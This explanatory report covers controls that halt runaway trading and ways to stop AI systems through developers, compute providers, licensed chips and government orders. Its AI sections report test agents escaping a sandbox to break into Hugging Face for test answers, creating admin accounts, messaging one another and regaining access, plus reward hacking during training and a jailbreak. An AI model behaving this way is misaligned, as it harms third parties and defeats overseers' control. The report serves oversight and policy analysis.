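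- **The bands themselves were wrong.** This can happen with a newly listed stock, after a stock split or similar event, or when a stock reopens from a pause without an auction.

The bands can be wrong. Suppose a $100 stock splits two for one, so each new share should be worth about $50. If the first trade is mistakenly made at $80, the processor may centre a 5 per cent band on that price and allow trades between $76 and $84. A trade at $80 is inside that band, even though the buyer has clearly overpaid. An exchange officer can replace the reference price with $50 and cancel the trade.

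FINRA's rule also covers cases where no bands are available. A separate provision lets FINRA cancel all affected trades, whatever their price, when seriously wrong information about a security's issuance distorts its price for several days, provided the trades have not settled.

These rules would give a firm like Knight even less help after its trades were made. If its orders pushed a stock up slowly enough for the price bands to follow, a purchase at three times the morning's price would stand. But the bands would prevent a sudden jump of that size, so the firm would have fewer extreme trades to try to cancel.

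FINRA had not amended its rule again by July 2026. The rule still lets FINRA cancel a wider range of trades outside regular hours, which will matter more as night trading grows. If a $100 stock trades off the exchanges at $106 at midnight, FINRA can cancel the trade, even though the new overnight bands allow prices up to 20 per cent from the reference price. A trade inside the bands is therefore less certain to stand at night than during the day.

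### Goldman Sachs's options error

On 20 August 2013 the investment bank Goldman Sachs sent erroneous orders to the options market, where exchanges had more freedom. An option is a contract to buy or sell something, usually 100 shares, at a set price. Goldman had installed new software to match its internal options orders with those of its clients. A configuration error made orders live when they should have waited for certain conditions, and priced them all at $1.

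SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges in under an hour. After the market opened, roughly 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes. Goldman had automatic blocks that stopped outgoing orders when their rate was too high, but an employee had lifted several of the blocks. The bank paid a $7 million penalty.

Many of the trades were far from any sensible price, and the exchanges cancelled or repriced a large number of them. Goldman lost $38 million but could have lost $500 million if all the trades had stood, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The $462 million difference is almost equal to Knight's entire loss.

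Goldman's relief came partly at the expense of the firms on the other side of its trades, and it depended on which exchange they had used. LaCapra and Frankel reported in *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* that the two NYSE options exchanges cancelled about 80 per cent of the erroneous contracts. The International Securities Exchange mostly adjusted prices instead. One firm could therefore lose a cheap option while another firm that had bought the same option kept it at a higher price.

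According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Themis Trading, staff at several exchanges spent hours reviewing the trades, and options exchanges had no common policy like the one for stocks. Traders on one NYSE options exchange could appeal until 9:30 the next morning. The exchange warned of a further delay before records would show which positions it had voided, according to Carrier Management (2013).

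Goldman probably did better than Knight more because of the prices of its orders than because options exchanges were more lenient. An order at $1 for an option worth $5 is an obvious mistake, and most of Knight's trades would have stood even under the options exchanges' rules.

The options exchanges agreed on common rules in May 2015. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; ISE Gemini, LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2015) explains why they generally prefer to adjust the price rather than cancel the trade. Options traders often hedge by trading the underlying stock straight away, so cancelling the option trade would leave them with only the hedge. Market makers also have to quote prices for more than 500,000 options, compared with about 7,000 securities in the stock market, and might quote less if exchanges often cancelled their trades.

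Under the 2015 rules, an exchange estimates the right price for the trade. For an option sold too cheaply, this is normally the best bid on any exchange just before the trade. The exchange then sets the new price slightly below that bid, so the firm that made the error still loses some money. The reduction is larger for bigger trades and triples above 1,000 contracts.

Suppose a firm mistakenly sells 2,000 contracts at $1 when the best bid is $5, and the basic reduction is 30 cents. The exchange triples the reduction to 90 cents and sets the price at $4.10. Measured against the bid, the firm's loss falls from $800,000 to $180,000. The buyer keeps the contracts at a discount, which helps cover the risk and cost of hedging them.

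Retail customers are sometimes treated more favourably, because they may not be watching the market all day and may have limited money in their accounts. The exchanges also kept some discretion. When no reliable bid or offer exists, their staff estimate the right price from evidence such as the prices of similar options.

### Cancellation in the EU

Article 48 of MiFID II requires EU trading venues to be able to cancel, vary or correct any transaction in exceptional cases. An EU stock exchange can therefore adjust a trade's price, as US options exchanges do, instead of cancelling the trade. The directive sets no percentage threshold for an exceptional case, so a firm has to check each venue's rules to find out whether its trade will stand. An error that spreads across several countries, as Citigroup's did in 2022, may come under several sets of rules.

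## Testing whether the layers work together

On 1 August 2012 the single-stock pauses and the cancellation rules worked as designed, and Knight still lost $461 million. Testing each control separately would not have exposed the gap between them. An examiner at a regulator or inside a firm also has to ask how the controls together would respond to a particular fault.

### How to run the test

The examiner starts with a list of faults, which can include past ones such as a router stuck in a loop, a mistyped order or a missing data feed. Because the next fault may be new, it also helps to cover each thing a fault could distort: the number, size and price of orders, and the data that the controls use. The examiner then takes each fault through four steps.

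1. Find the first control that would stop the fault without human help, and how long it would take.
2. Multiply that time by the rate of loss.
3. Assume that this control has failed, and repeat the estimate for the next one.
4. Check whether the two controls depend on the same data, software or people.

The last step matters because a shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of a second control. Suppose two controls each fail one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a hundred. If half of each control's failures come from faults in a price feed they share, both fail together about five times in a hundred.

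The Industry Working Group recommended overlapping but independent checks in 2012 because no single safeguard covers every situation. EU rules apply the same principle. According to ESMA, a firm should not rely solely on a trading venue's checks. A broker that lets clients trade through its systems must run its own checks, separate from any its clients use.

### Two invented faults

Both of these faults happen at an invented US firm during regular trading hours. The firm blocks any order worth more than $5 million, larger than five times the stock's average daily volume, or priced more than 15 per cent from the market. It blocks all new orders once its total position reaches $500 million. It uses five exchanges and has told each one to block its orders at a credit limit of $1 billion.

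In one test scenario, a router receives 200 customer orders across 150 stocks at 10:00 a.m., averaging 500 shares, and starts repeating them. It makes 1,000 trades a second, each for 100 shares at about $20. It buys half the stocks and sells the other half short, so the firm's position grows by $2 million a second. If the firm loses 7 per cent of the position, as Knight did, it loses $140,000 for every second the router keeps trading.

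At 11:00 a.m., a trader who wants to sell 2,000 shares of a $20 stock enters 200,000 by mistake and accepts any price down to $17. The stock normally trades 50,000 shares a day, and buyers are bidding for only 10,000 shares between $20 and $18, the lower limit of its price band.

| Control | Small trades in 150 stocks | Large sale of one stock |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on single orders | No response, since each order is worth about $2,000 | No response, since the order is worth $4 million, is 400 per cent of daily volume and is priced 15 per cent below the market |
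| Comparison with the parent order, if the firm has one | Stops the router after about one second, at a loss of $140,000 | No response, because the parent order is itself wrong |
| Firm's $500 million position limit | Blocks all orders after 4 minutes 10 seconds, at a loss of $35 million | No response |
| LULD | May pause some of the smaller stocks | Prevents sales below $18 and pauses the stock after 15 seconds, at a loss of about $10,000 |
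| Exchange credit limits | Block orders after 41 minutes 40 seconds, at a loss of $350 million | No response |
| Clearing house monitoring | May send an alert but does not stop trading | Probably no response |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | No response, because the buying and selling roughly balance | No response |
| Trades left to cancel | Almost none, because they took place inside the price bands | None, for the same reason |

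Without a parent-order check, the firm depends on its own position limit to stop the router. If that limit fails, the next automatic stop comes more than 37 minutes later, when the position has reached $5 billion. The exchange warnings DTCC described, at 50, 70 and 90 per cent of a limit, could prompt staff to act sooner, but the first would arrive after nearly 21 minutes, when the firm would already have lost about $175 million.

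In the single-stock sale, the pause gives the trader about five minutes to cancel the remaining 190,000 shares. If the shares aren't cancelled, they could all sell at $17 in the reopening auction, bringing the loss to $580,000. A daily-volume limit of 30 per cent would have blocked the order, since it rejects anything above 15,000 shares. At night, the same stock would have a lower band of about $16 and no automatic pause, so the order could trade straight down to $17.

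### How one stop can affect another

Disconnecting a firm can cause a pause in a stock it was trading correctly. Suppose a stock trades at $40 with a lower band of $38, and buyers are bidding for 5,000 shares between those prices. A market maker is bidding for 3,000 of them. If an exchange cuts the market maker off because of a fault elsewhere in the firm's business, bids for only 2,000 shares remain. A seller of 4,000 shares then uses up those bids and leaves 2,000 shares on offer at $38, which starts the 15-second countdown to a pause.

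Other traders often fill such a gap in time. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses that year, so only about one limit state in nine led to a pause. That ratio may be a poor guide when a large market maker stops quoting in hundreds of stocks at once, particularly in a falling market. Before relying on a kill switch, an examiner should find out how many stocks get most of their nearby bids from the firm.

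A pause has the opposite weakness because it leaves the faulty firm connected. Suppose the invented router triggers pauses in ten of its 150 stocks and the firm's position limit has failed. In the next five minutes, the router would add about $560 million to the firm's position in the other 140. If its orders in the paused stocks are still open, they could also distort the reopening auctions.

A pause can also leave a firm without a hedge, and because the pause applies to every venue, the firm cannot go to another exchange. Suppose the firm owns $10 million of one stock and is about to short a similar stock when trading in the second stock pauses. If both stocks fall by 3 per cent before the firm can short the second one, it loses $300,000 that the hedge would have covered.

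### The NYSE opening of 24 January 2023

During a fault at the NYSE in 2023, pausing, repairing the fault and cancelling trades all depended on whether staff knew what had gone wrong. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), a settlement in which the exchange neither admitted nor denied the findings.

On the evening of 23 January, NYSE staff turned on the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance. When they later tried to shut it down, they sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check of the backup failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff assumed unfinished maintenance was the only reason and marked the check as resolved.

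Both systems were running when the public price feed began accepting connections at 1:01 a.m. The backup connected first for 2,824 of the 3,421 NYSE-listed securities and sent quotes with a price and quantity of zero. The exchange's software treated any quote as proof that a security's opening auction, which matches waiting orders at a single price to start the day, had already taken place.

Staff noticed at 1:48 a.m. that both systems were active, shut down the backup and restarted the main system. The restart cleared the false record, but another NYSE system had kept a copy and sent it back. By about 3:33 a.m. staff believed they had fixed everything.

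| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. | The NYSE starts trading 2,824 securities without an auction, and 84 of them almost immediately enter LULD pauses |
| 9:48 | The NYSE announces that its status is normal |
| 9:50 | The SEC contacts the NYSE, which attributes the pauses to a client's quotes |
| 10:09 | Staff discover that some auctions did not take place |
| 10:19 | The NYSE reports the failure to the SEC |
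| 10:21 | The NYSE tells its members |
| 10:53 | Staff still do not know how many securities are affected |

LULD normally takes its first reference price from the opening auction. When there was no opening auction, it used the first trade, which no price band had limited. In the 84 securities that paused, that trade was far from prices elsewhere, so the bands were set around the wrong price. The pauses were still useful because each one ended with an auction, which replaced the opening auction the security had missed.

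The pauses also misled the staff investigating them. The staff confirmed that quotes had stayed at the edge of the bands long enough to cause a pause, but did not ask why the bands were at those prices. The number of pauses was itself a strong warning. The whole US market averaged about seven in the first 15 minutes of the day in 2025, according to the LULD Operating Committee.

The same bad prices triggered another automatic control. It restricted short selling in 81 securities because they had fallen by at least 10 per cent, even though the exchange's own error had caused the falls.

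The NYSE cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities, most of them that day and the rest the next, according to its statement in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). These trades took place before the exchange received the price bands, and their prices differed from a reference price by more than the normal band width. The NYSE let later trades stand, even where a bad first trade had put the bands in the wrong position. It also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant to exclude them from the day's official high and low prices.

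The exchange paid its members more than $5.77 million for their losses, and in March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty. The SEC found that the exchange had no written procedure for checking whether opening auctions had taken place. The NYSE now makes that check, requires a second person to approve any override of a failed system check, and keeps its own record of completed auctions.

### Berkshire Hathaway, 3 June 2024

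In 2024 the price bands themselves were wrong. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), the exchange group that oversees the price feed for NYSE-listed stocks, had a problem with the bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. It said new software might have been the cause, according to Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024). AccessWDUN reported that the CTA listed 40 symbols the fault might have affected, including Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares but not its Class B shares.

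At about 9:50, the price of a Class A share fell within seconds from about $622,000 to about $185. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told Global Trading that the data meant to prevent extreme trades had probably helped to cause them. In his account, when the wrong bands reached brokers, their systems cancelled orders at the true price, which left almost nobody to trade with. The pauses came only after trading had begun at the wrong prices.

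The NYSE halted Berkshire's shares, and the CTA moved the feed to a second data centre that still ran the old software. The move fixed the price bands but exposed a fault at another exchange, IEX, whose quotes stopped updating for stocks with symbols beginning with A to D. A drill that tested only the CTA's own switch to its backup would have missed the IEX fault.

Trading in Berkshire's shares was halted for about an hour and three-quarters. In *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, a letter to the SEC, the chief executive of Interactive Brokers writes that the public feed still showed a last price of about $185 and that some retail customers placed orders to buy at any price (Galik, 2024). They were presumably hoping to pay about $185.

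| Time | What happened to Berkshire's Class A shares |
|---|---|
| About 9:50 a.m. | The price falls to about $185 and the NYSE halts trading |
| 10:27 | The problem with the price bands ends |
| 11:35:54 | The NYSE reopens the shares at $648,000 |
| 98 seconds later | The price peaks at $741,971.39, then falls by more than $100,000 within seconds |
| Nearly 4 p.m. | The NYSE cancels the trades at very low prices |
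| About 6:30 p.m. | The exchanges refuse to cancel the trades at very high prices |

The NYSE and other exchanges cancelled trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. That cut-off is exactly 3 per cent below $622,390, which matches the standard threshold for a stock above $50. Three per cent above $622,390 is about $641,062, so even the reopening price would have been too high under the older rules. But in 2022 the exchanges gave up the power to cancel most daytime trades inside the price bands, and these higher-priced trades were inside them.

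In the first five minutes after a stock reopens, the LULD reference price averages only the trades since the reopening, so the bands followed the price upward. Berkshire was in Tier 2, with a 10 per cent band, so its reference price had to rise only about 4 per cent from the reopening price, to roughly $674,500, for a trade at the peak to be allowed.

Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million, including losses on hedges, according to a company notice carried by Markets Media. The NYSE rejected the company's compensation claims, although Galik wrote that some other firms received payments.

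Galik asked the SEC to restore the exchanges' discretion to cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary cases, perhaps only if most exchanges agreed. The company would have benefited from such a power, and sellers who had traded at permitted prices would have been unsure whether their trades would stand. Galik also proposed giving the last orderly price before a halt some weight in the reference price for five to ten minutes after reopening. This seems better because it would slow the bands' movement without creating that uncertainty.

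Changing the order of repairs might have helped more. Galik argued that many customers could have cancelled their orders if the NYSE had removed the $185 trades and corrected the displayed price before reopening. This would have lengthened the halt, but the exchange had already kept trading in the shares halted for more than an hour after the bands were repaired.

### What an examiner should ask to see

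Trip counts are a good place to start. The examiner should ask how often, when and why each control triggered, and compare the figures with those from a normal period. Some LULD figures are public. The LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page has quarterly reports on pauses and on clearly erroneous trades, of which there were none in the last quarter of 2024. If a count is unusual, someone should check both the control and the data it relies on.

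The firm should also record each false stop, its length and its cost. In the invented router fault, the $500 million limit saves $315 million compared with waiting for the exchanges. If a false stop costs $100,000, the firm could accept about 3,000 of them for each fault of that kind and still save money. This calculation leaves out the cost to customers and other traders, so the examiner should ask for those figures too.

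Drill records should show how long each step took, which steps failed and when someone fixed them. MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2024) required certain members to take part in the 2025 test of the market-wide breakers, but taking part does not prove that a firm could handle a halt well. A useful drill would include reopening, with staff deciding which trades to cancel and correcting the last price before trading resumes.

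The examiner can easily test contact lists by calling the people on them. The Industry Working Group wanted exchanges to have the right contacts at each firm, and it wanted firms to have a procedure for passing a warning to someone with authority. The examiner should call without notice, at lunchtime and during the new overnight sessions, and record how long it takes to reach someone who can stop trading.

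Finally, the examiner should ask for a dated list of every change to a limit, with the reason, the approver and, for a temporary change, the end date. ESMA says firms must timestamp, approve and record material changes to their trading algorithms and systems, such as changes to risk thresholds. With the list, the examiner can rerun the invented faults using the loosest limits that were in force. If staff had temporarily raised the $500 million limit to $2 billion and forgotten to lower it, the router would run for nearly 17 minutes and lose $140 million.

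## Stopping an AI system at the developer or the data centre

The developer of an AI system can usually stop it directly, and so can the compute provider, which operates the data centres or cloud services the system runs on. Some developers own their data centres and fill both roles.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the model on data. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs or actions. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.

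An AI model's weights are a file, and anyone who has a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. A company can therefore stop only the copies it controls.

### What each company can stop

| Who acts | Stop | What it halts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | End a session | One conversation or one agent's task | The user's next session |
| Developer | Suspend an account | Everything one customer runs through the developer | Other customers' use |
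| Developer | Remove a capability | One function, such as internet access | The model's other work |
| Developer | Withdraw a model | All inference the developer controls | Copies that others hold |
| Developer | Pause a training run | Work on a new model | Existing models |
| Compute provider | Revoke credentials | Access to the provider's services | Programs already running, in some cases |
| Compute provider | Shut down machines | Whatever runs on them | The customer's other machines |
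| Compute provider | Suspend a customer | All of that customer's work with the provider | The customer's work elsewhere |
| Compute provider | Close a site | Every customer's work in one data centre | Other sites |

The narrowest stops can be automatic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a system it uses in its security tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A business that uses agents can also have its own switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that halts a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs.

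A developer can also withdraw a model temporarily. OpenAI paused internal access to one model after staff noticed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. It then wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

A developer can sometimes undo damage that occurs during training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of a training run because the model had begun to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic restarted from an earlier saved version and changed the training tasks. But a developer cannot roll back what an agent has already done to someone else's computers.

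### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

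The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published after its investigation.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff to suspicious activity, and they trace it to a test. The on-call team advises that stopping the test is not required. |
| 5 July | An internal service has failed, and staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it. They take it offline. |
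| 7 July | Security tests resume on a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion. |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the test. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family. |
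| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives. |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family. |

According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.

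OpenAI's best opportunity to prevent the breach came two weeks beforehand, on 27 June. Staff knew which test was causing the activity and could have ended it, but judged they did not need to. As at Knight Capital, people saw a warning and let the system keep running. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also found that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of messages the agents were leaving one another.

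Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disable 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. It took nine days after the test stopped to find the last active version of the research model's family, even though OpenAI controlled all the machines.

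### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out the company's new procedure, which has two 30-minute periods.

1. Automated monitors check the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after they detect something concerning.
2. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

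Under the new rule, staff must pause the test unless they have a reason to let it continue, which reverses the default they followed in June. The rule might not have covered the June warning, because it applies only to the most serious alerts.

If both steps take the full time, an agent can keep working for an hour after the monitors detect a problem. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m., and by 5:04 they had shared working credentials with other agents. A pause an hour after the first extraction would have been too late to stop them sharing credentials, but it would have prevented most of the next two days' activity.

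OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have left enough time to act even after an hour's delay. But the company made this estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and a new kind of attack could be harder to detect.

The pause also depends on people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own text, it is up to staff. When the technical report came out, OpenAI was still building a way to end a test if nobody responded to the alert, and a tool to find and halt tests across the company by agent, task or type of work. According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

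Staff may also dismiss a real alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's demand for a conclusive answer should help, but staff who receive many false alarms may become less careful.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the inference it covers. The company requires monitoring when a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in tests. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring for all tool use.

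### What a compute provider sees and may do

A compute provider knows who pays for an account, which machines the customer rents, and how much power and network traffic those machines use. It usually cannot tell what a model is doing, because customers run their own software, often encrypt their data, and expect the provider not to read it. The provider may recognise a large training run because thousands of chips work together for weeks, but an agent breaking into a company's systems can look much like one doing ordinary programming.

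The account holder may not be responsible either. In the July incident, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for their attack on Hugging Face. They did not break into Modal's own platform. Modal could have shut down the application, but the models were running at OpenAI and could have looked for another base.

Standard cloud contracts generally let a provider suspend a customer that breaks its acceptable-use rules, threatens its security or fails to pay. They do not usually require the provider to look for dangerous AI behaviour. Large developers often negotiate their own confidential terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a provider would have to give before suspending them.

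A provider also has commercial reasons to hesitate. Suspending a large developer could interrupt service for millions of people and lead to a claim for damages if the provider was wrong. The provider is more likely to act quickly if the developer asks it to, or if a government has the legal power to order it to.

### Copies beyond one company's reach

A developer may run the same model with several compute providers so that its service survives a failure at one of them. Suppose it divides the work equally among three, and one provider shuts off its machines. Two-thirds of the capacity remains, and the developer's software may automatically send users to the other two providers because it treats the shutdown like any other outage. The developer can withdraw the model from all three, but no single provider can.

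Even the developer cannot stop a copy of the weights that somebody else has downloaded or stolen. Some developers publish their weights, and deleting the original file afterwards does not affect the copies.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI system is fairly simple if it runs only in known data centres. If it has spread across many personal computers, they consider it unclear whether anyone could shut it down. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting off parts of the electricity grid, which would also harm everyone else who depends on it. Keeping dangerous weights from spreading in the first place is much easier. They also suggest strong identity checks at cloud companies and other online services, to make it harder for a rogue system to rent machines.

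Copies outside the developer's control also have benefits. Hugging Face used open-source models to investigate the July intrusion, and no developer could have cut off its access during the response.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Several proposals would put the stop in the chip, so that it works wherever the chip is. The usual method is offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence.

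The most detailed design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would build thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would control something the chip cannot work without.

1. When the chip is switched on, each circuit has an allowance of zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever has authority to license the chip.
3. If the authority approves, it returns a licence that is valid only for that number, which prevents anyone from using an old licence again.
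4. The circuit checks the licence and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden or disconnected from the internet. To get round the licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up only about 0.5 per cent of a current high-end AI chip.

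This would be a slow way to handle an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not disable chips in legitimate use. If a licence covered three days of work at full speed, a chip could keep running for three days after the authority stopped issuing licences, or for six days at half speed. The break-in at Hugging Face took only about two days. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

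Licensing also creates a new target for attackers. Someone who stole the authority's secret keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backup copies and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. The design does not specify who those parties should be.

New hardware would not affect chips already in use. An earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), was meant to address this by changing firmware, the basic software built into a chip. The goal was to have it ready within a year, ideally as an update to chips already sold, but Petrie warns that a firmware lock could have a single weak point for a skilled attacker to target. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" for governments,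 and notes that manufacturers would probably include it only if a law or treaty required them to.

Parts of the technology already exist, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose 2024 proposal Axios describes. These parts would need to be much harder to tamper with.

### What a coordinated halt would need

Chip licensing is one of dozens of measures that Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assess in their July 2025 paper. They ask what governments would need in order to jointly halt dangerous AI work, and rate how ready the technology is for each measure. Some of their ratings are below.

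| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres | High |
| Control chips at the data centre, for example with kill switches | High |
| Limit the publication of weights | High |
| Move AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protect weights from theft | Medium |
| Control AI work through features built into chips | Low |
| Monitor or restrict AI work with software | Low |
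| Control personal computers | Low |

A high rating means there is no technological obstacle, and a low one means the measure has no working prototype. Highly rated measures are not necessarily in use. For instance, a data-centre operator can already cut power to its machines, but governments have no shared system for deciding which machines to turn off or checking that others have done the same.

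The ratings suggest that shutting down all known data centres would be technically easier than a selective shutdown. To stop dangerous work while letting hospitals and businesses keep using AI, an authority would have to tell the two apart, and the software and chip features that might help are among the least ready.

Limits on training can prevent developers from building a dangerous model, but once such a model exists, the authorities have to restrict inference. The paper argues that governments should start tracking chips soon, because tracking them will become harder as more chips spread.

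### An emergency stop and a planned delay

An emergency stop halts a running system, usually because of a warning or an accident, whereas a planned delay postpones work that has not begun. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.

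Amodei said the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted it. The company would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training each model that advances the frontier, it also plans to wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic's current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

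A delay of this kind can give a developer time to build better controls before it has a more capable model to contain. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were using models that already existed. Amodei does not regard such a delay as a step towards a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

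OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training earlier in 2026 in response to incidents, but they used the time mainly to prepare for future models. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks after its own models had gained unauthorised access to computer systems during tests.

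Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Amodei's delay was planned in advance, but Anthropic still chose its length and can decide when to end it.

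## Ordering an AI system to stop by government authority

Anthropic chose to delay its next model, but in June 2026 the US government made it withdraw access to two models already on the market. Congress had passed no law for shutting down an AI system, so the government relied on export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. A bill now before Congress would create a specific power to shut down AI systems. In Britain, a group of MPs has proposed letting the government shut down data centres. Since August, the European Commission has been able to seek a model's withdrawal from the EU market.

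### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Foreign persons included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported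 that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business.

The order left US citizens free to use the models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone because, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. To comply more narrowly, it would have needed proof of citizenship or residence in advance from hundreds of millions of people, which is a lot to ask for an order that might never come.

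Anthropic's other models kept working, including Mythos Preview, an earlier version that about 200 organisations could use. The technology company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed they still had access to it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join the same programme but learned after the order that it would not get access. It was unclear how Anthropic chose which organisations could use the older model.

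### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the export control was a last resort. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said another part of the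 department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) and said it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Later tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

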